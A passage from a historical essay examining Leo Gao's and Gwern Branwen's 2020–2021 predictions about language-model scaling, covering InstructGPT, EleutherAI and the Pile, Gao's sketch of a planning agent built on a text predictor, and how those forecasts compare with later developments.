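- Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. This used 33,000 prompts.
- Reinforcement learning then adjusted the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts.

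Contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. When GPT-3 got a few-shot prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

The results partly support both sides of the 2020 dispute. Fine-tuning beat clever prompting, as nostalgebraist expected. But he had imagined a separate round of fine-tuning for each problem, and OpenAI needed only one round to let users ask for whatever they liked. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although its extra training had contained very little of either. This is much closer to Gao's picture of a single general model, though Gao missed how badly the raw model responded to requests.

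Size still mattered. The contractors were judging which answer they liked better, and a small model can give polite, relevant answers without being very capable. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) includes a task in which models had to remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time, the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, and the largest GPT-3, which had no instruction training, 38.5%.

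Gao also wondered in a footnote why OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-3 for individual tasks. Some people suspected that the results were poor, and he thought a model this large might overfit, memorising the training examples and doing badly on new ones. *LoRA* (2021) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3 could work. It used MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a kind of task that GPT-3 had handled badly from prompts. Fine-tuning all of GPT-3's parameters gave 89.5%, while freezing the model and training only 4.7 million added parameters gave 91.7%. GPT-3's size gave it little advantage here, since DeBERTa XXL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads in both directions, reached 91.8%.

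Another footnote attributes many of GPT-3's mistakes, especially in arithmetic and rhyming, to tokenisation, because the model's input is whole tokens rather than individual letters or digits. This convincingly explains its trouble with spelling tasks, such as turning a reversed word back round, which it could almost never do even after a hundred examples. It explains at most part of the trouble with arithmetic. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly but multiplied them correctly only 29% of the time, although the numbers were split into tokens in the same way in both tasks. All eight sizes of GPT-3 also used the same tokens, yet the largest was nearly ten times as accurate at three-digit addition as the next largest. Tokenisation probably made arithmetic harder to learn without setting a limit on it.

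### "Only a matter of time"

In the last step of his argument, Gao goes from saying that a model might someday reach "human levels of generalization in NLP" (natural language processing) to claiming that it is only a matter of time until this becomes practical. That follows only if the improvement continues far enough, someone can pay for it, and "human levels" has a definite meaning.

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and would probably need help from another method. They suggested learning goals from people, reinforcement learning and adding images. Gao's summary leaves this passage out, though it describes the following six years rather well. The passage also limits what Gao can conclude from the smooth curve, which was evidence about scaling prediction alone, because the models that later came closest to human performance combined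 prediction with other methods.

Cost is a less serious difficulty than it looked, because better training methods and cheaper computation made progress less expensive than GPT-3's curve suggested. Gao's maxim about the possible becoming practical holds here, though mostly for reasons he did not give.

The phrase "human levels" is the hardest part to interpret, because Gao does not say whether he means scoring as well as people on tests or learning as they do. On test scores, the comparison depends on which tests are used. GPT-3 answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from the American college entrance exam correctly, compared with 57% for the average applicant, but it did no better than chance at judging whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences. It was nowhere near learning as people do, since it needed far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

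Even with a definition, the trend in the loss would not be enough to predict a date. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that scaling laws predict the loss well but that abilities on particular tasks can appear unpredictably, and that researchers still argue about whether such sudden abilities are real. Part of the effect is arithmetic. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and the model gets each digit right 44% of the time, independently. It will get the whole answer right 0.44³, or 8.5%, of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 93%, it will get the whole answer right 80% of the time. A modest-looking gain in prediction can therefore make a useless skill reliable, and a forecaster who has only the loss curve doesn't know how many steps a task contains or how accurate each has to be. The date also depends on how much companies decide to spend each year, which scaling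 laws don't cover.

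## From text predictor to AGI: Gao's next essays and his circle

In May 2020 Gao predicted human-level generalisation in language. Eleven weeks later, in *Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, 2020), he described how to turn a language model into a primitive artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He now wrote, "Predicting text is equivalent to AI." He still relied on the curves from OpenAI's paper, but he added an argument about what a model must learn in order to predict text well, and a design for using that knowledge.

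### EleutherAI

Between the two posts, Gao helped found EleutherAI. In the summer of 2020, Connor Leahy posted on a chat server about training a very large model, apparently as a joke, and Gao replied "this but unironically", according to EleutherAI's history of its first year. They started the group with Sid Black in July.

EleutherAI wanted to build a model like GPT-3 and give it away, since OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept its parameters private. The group gave three reasons. First, it argued that safety researchers need to look inside large models, and that GPT-3 had shown that models of this size do not cause catastrophes. Second, it argued that OpenAI had already done more than 99% of the damage by publishing its paper, because every well-funded organisation now knew that the method worked. Third, it argued that holding models back would not protect public debate, which propagandists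 could already attack by other means. The group's first big result was the Pile, a free collection of training text whose development Gao led. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions and program code. The group's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, followed in 2022 with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's number. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they believed it was the largest model of its kind that anyone could download.

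The second reason gives some of the missing support for Gao's maxim about the possible becoming practical, because once a laboratory shows that something works, others will pay to copy it.

Gao and colleagues also repeated his claim about returns after measuring GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the Pile, where they saw "a clear scaling law without diminishing returns". OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the four GPT-3 models in its API, so the team assumed 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Gao later concluded that the three smaller models had about 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion, and Black and colleagues used those figures. By those estimates, the largest model was 500 times the size of the smallest, rather than 65 times, so each tenfold increase in size had brought about a third less improvement than the team's chart suggested.

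GPT-NeoX-20B is a reminder that size was never the whole story. With five worked examples in the prompt, its average score rose by 6.0 points, while a 13-billion-parameter model from Facebook gained only 1.8. Black and colleagues suspected that the Pile made the difference, though they had no firm explanation. They also let training run into a second pass through the data because the loss kept falling. They stopped after 400 billion tokens, EleutherAI recalls, or 20 per parameter, and so hit DeepMind's Chinchilla ratio by accident before DeepMind had published it. (The step count in the paper implies about 470 billion tokens, which is still close.)

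### Asking a text predictor to plan

Gao admitted in August 2020 that GPT-3 was not an AGI. It had no memory of past conversations and could not pursue a goal. He based his argument that text predictors could lead to AGI on what the training loss rewards.

Spelling and grammar account for most of what makes text predictable, so a model learns them first. After that it can improve only by getting subtler things right, such as whether a story contradicts itself. In Gao's rough illustration, producing plausible strings of words gets a model halfway to perfect prediction. Grammar covers half of the remaining distance, staying on topic half of what is left, and logical consistency half again. Logical consistency therefore accounts for only about 6% of the total, but a model that keeps improving must eventually learn it. To improve further, the model needs some picture of the world that the text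 describes. The limit is the entropy of text, the part of the loss that no model can remove, and a model that reached it would produce writing that nobody could tell from a person's.

One can use this picture of the world by describing a situation and asking the model what happens next. Gao's design asks such questions in a loop. His example goal was to get as many paperclips as possible, a common one in writing about AI risk.

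1. A program gives the model a description of the current situation and asks for a list of possible actions.
2. The program asks what would follow from each action and from further actions after it, and how many paperclips would result.
3. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, familiar from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, samples many of these imagined sequences. It estimates the value of a first action as (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n, where each r is the reward at the end of one sequence that starts with that action, and picks the action with the highest value.
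4. The model breaks the chosen action into smaller steps and translates them into code, shell commands or key presses, which a computer carries out.
5. Other software turns the outcome, perhaps a web page or a screenshot, into text. The model summarises what matters, adds it to the description of the situation and deletes what it no longer needs.

The search is the weakest part, because errors build up over a sequence of predicted steps. If the model predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, it gets a ten-step plan right only 35% of the time. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward also favours plans whose reward the model overestimates. As Gao says, the model's answers approximate what the average person expects to happen, which may be wrong.

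Gao wrote that his "biggest and most likely to be wrong" assumption was that bigger models would have better models of the world. He split it into two questions, whether the loss would ever get close enough to the entropy of text and how close it had to get. He thought the answer to the first was most likely yes, and considered this the main lesson of GPT-3. Nobody knew the answer to the second, but he expected models with 1, 10 and 100 trillion parameters to provide the evidence.

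In a footnote he tried to estimate the distance. People who showed off GPT-3 usually generated several samples and published the best one. If the best of N samples is good enough, then samples that good make up about 1/N of the model's output. A model that always wrote that well would have to give them N times the probability, which is an improvement of log₂(N) bits for the whole sample. Spread over a sample of L tokens, this comes to

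log₂(N) / L bits per token

For the best of 5 samples, each 200 tokens long, the result is 2.32 / 200, or about 0.012 bits.

That is a suspiciously small improvement. It equals 0.008 in the natural-logarithm units of GPT-3's loss, and by OpenAI's formula about 10% more compute would achieve it. That much extra compute is unlikely to have made GPT-3's typical sample as good as its best of five, because training lowers the loss in whatever way is easiest, and memorising more names lowers it just as well as writing more coherently. Gao made this point in 2021 and called the estimate a lower bound.

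### The design and the agents of 2026

Gwern Branwen recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that people began connecting GPT-3 to web browsers almost as soon as the API opened. Language-model agents are now ordinary tools, especially for programming, and they resemble Gao's sketch in many ways.

| Part | Gao's design, 2020 | Typical coding agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | A separate program searches a tree of imagined outcomes | The model reasons in writing, acts, and reads the real result |
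| Memory | A text summary that the model edits | The text of the session, which the model summarises when it gets too long |
| Input | Software converts everything to text | Text, and often images directly |
| Output | Code, shell commands or key presses | Much the same |
| Training | Prompts, with fine-tuning if they are not enough | Extensive reinforcement learning on tasks |

Gao was right about most of the connections between the model and the computer but wrong about where the planning would happen. A coding agent seldom has to predict whether a change will work, because it can run the tests and undo the change if they fail. Models trained with reinforcement learning also plan within their written reasoning, so most agents don't need an outside program to do the searching. Gao had mentioned further training only in a footnote, as a fallback in case "asking nicely" wasn't good enough.

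His broader bet, that a text predictor could become the core of a system that acts, has held up well. Doubters in 2020 could reasonably have said that such a system would need a different kind of model.

### Two ways for the curve to end

Gao's May 2020 post did not discuss alignment. By January 2021 he and his colleagues were writing that the Pile might bring powerful AI sooner, before anyone had solved its safety problems. They accepted this risk partly because they thought stopping technological development was nearly impossible. In June 2021 Gao published *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models*, which EleutherAI presented as its first contribution to alignment research. He warned at the start that experiments would probably prove the post wrong within a year.

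In the new essay, Gao gave a better argument for why a text predictor should model the world at all. A program that only has to predict Wikipedia articles can get by on correlations between words. If tweets are added to the training text, it has to learn most of its correlations afresh, because tweets share little with Wikipedia on the surface. A program that models the people who write the articles and tweets can reuse much of what it has already learned. Varied data therefore makes modeling the world more efficient relative to learning correlations between words. Gao admitted there was hardly any experimental evidence for this yet.

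He then asked how the scaling law would end, since the loss can't fall to zero. In his weak scenario, the loss drifts away from the curve, or approaches its limit so slowly that the necessary compute is unaffordable. Models keep memorising town names and typing errors and never learn logic. Such models would not be dangerous or need to be aligned. In the strong scenario, the loss follows the curve all the way down. Once the model has learned the easy things, its reasoning improves quickly, perhaps at a scale only a few orders of magnitude beyond the models of 2021. He thought there was a fair chance of this.

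Gao expected very little warning in the strong scenario, because reasoning has so little effect on the average loss. In Branwen's example, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has to guess between "he" and "she" loses one bit at that word compared with a model that knows the answer. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the mistake, but it would barely show on a chart of the loss, and mistakes in logic are even rarer.

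Neither scenario describes what followed. OpenAI's flat years resembled the weak scenario, and the steep fall in its loss in 2026 resembled the strong one. But in both scenarios reasoning depends on the pretraining loss, and during the flat years reasoning improved a great deal through reinforcement learning. Gao had, however, written that a training objective with more weight on logical coherence would invalidate his picture and bring highly capable models sooner, though he thought such an objective was very hard to get right. Rewarding a model for correct answers is close to what he described.

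His warning was half right. Loss is a poor guide to reasoning, since GPT-4o and the much stronger o1 have nearly equal losses, but other measures did show the progress as it happened. Windows on Theory (2026), a blog whose author works at OpenAI, describes exponential improvement continuing into early 2026, most visibly in METR's well-known graph of how long a task AI agents can complete.

The rest of the 2021 essay is about how to make such models safe. Gao's most ambitious idea was to extract a model of human values from them, because a system that predicts human writing well should contain some representation of what people care about. Researchers might find that representation by studying the model's internals, or fine-tune the model to use it, and it could then serve as the reward for training another system. Gao gave this about a 10% chance of working. Even if it worked, he wanted only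 a roughly aligned system that could help solve the harder problem, because the extracted values might not hold up under strong optimisation.

The reward models behind InstructGPT and its successors resemble this idea but are less ambitious. They also build on what a pretrained model has learned about people, but they don't require anyone to locate human values inside it. The more ambitious version is still unproven. Gao thought the most likely default outcome was a system that only answers questions, since GPT-3 was nearly one already. The chatbots of the next few years fit that description until companies turned them into agents.

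### Gwern Branwen and the arms race

*The Scaling Hypothesis* is the essay most similar to Gao's post. Branwen dated it 28 May 2020, one day before Gao's first version, though he kept adding to it for months. Like Gao, he was surprised by GPT-3. Earlier models had made him think that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that growth beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify, but GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and its performance still followed the trend.

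nostalgebraist treats the two men's arguments as roughly the same. They are not independent, either. Gao quoted Branwen in August 2020 and thanked him for his feedback on the 2021 essay, so their agreement counts for less than two separate readings of the evidence would.

Branwen went further than Gao had in May by explaining why better prediction should produce general skills. He followed an imaginary model through training, using illustrative numbers. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Between 1 and 2 bits, the model writes a few sentences that sound human. People score about 0.7. Branwen argued that the last few tenths of a bit require most of what we call intelligence, because the remaining mistakes involve things like cause and effect and other people's motives.

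This would explain why a perfect predictor needs general skills, but training might never find them. Researchers were still debating this question, and Branwen suggested that a large network contains a huge number of possible smaller solutions. In his account, training finds memorisation first because it is the easiest to learn. But the internet contains more sums than a model can memorise, and eventually a procedure for addition takes up less room than a growing list of answers, so training favours the procedure. Similarly, a model trained on enough different tasks does better with a general method for learning new ones, which is how Branwen explained few-shot prompting.

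Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter that the argument alone could not rule out the possibility that a model would need 10¹⁰⁰ parameters. He thought the measured scaling laws and the success of large models made it credible. He called the hypothesis easily the most important one for forecasting AI, but he knew of only three or four researchers who had changed what they worked on because of it.

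Branwen also tried to estimate how much progress remained, but he mixed up the units. He put GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, which made it look as though GPT-3 had halved the loss. The first number is in bits, while the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the drop was about 25%. Even this is approximate, because the two losses were measured on different texts. The correction helps his case, because OpenAI's formula predicts that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss by a further 28%, about as much as the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 that had just impressed people.

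Branwen guessed that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to predict text at human level. This would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020, but only about $1 billion by 2038 if the price of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months. Branwen called his own extrapolation irresponsible, but it did include a date, which Gao never gave.

His nearer estimate, that a trillion-parameter model would cost $10 million to $100 million, was sound for the training methods of 2020. Trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, such a model would need 5.7 times the compute and cost about $26 million at Li's price for GPT-3. Under Chinchilla's ratio, however, it would need 20 trillion tokens and cost about $1.8 billion at the same price. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Branwen, 2022), he took the Chinchilla result into account and predicted that Google's PaLM, with 540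 billion parameters, would remain the largest model that uses all its parameters for every token. Outsiders can't properly check this because the leading companies have stopped publishing model sizes.

Branwen was furthest off about how other organisations would react. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. He argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had the money and the hardware but did not believe in scaling the way OpenAI did. In late October he wrote that nobody else had yet trained a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG, which was a tenth of GPT-3's size. By May 2022 he was reporting that several organisations had built their own GPT-3s and that Google Brain and DeepMind were prioritising scaling.

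Branwen then predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT six months later, and the big companies rushed to follow. Branwen has since called this his most important wrong prediction. By his account, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and build a competitor. In October 2025 Branwen added the note "Roughly, yes" to a passage in his original essay where he had asked whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards models a hundred times larger. These models would be trained on video and robotics as well as text, and would form the core of agents that learn and plan across thousands of tasks.
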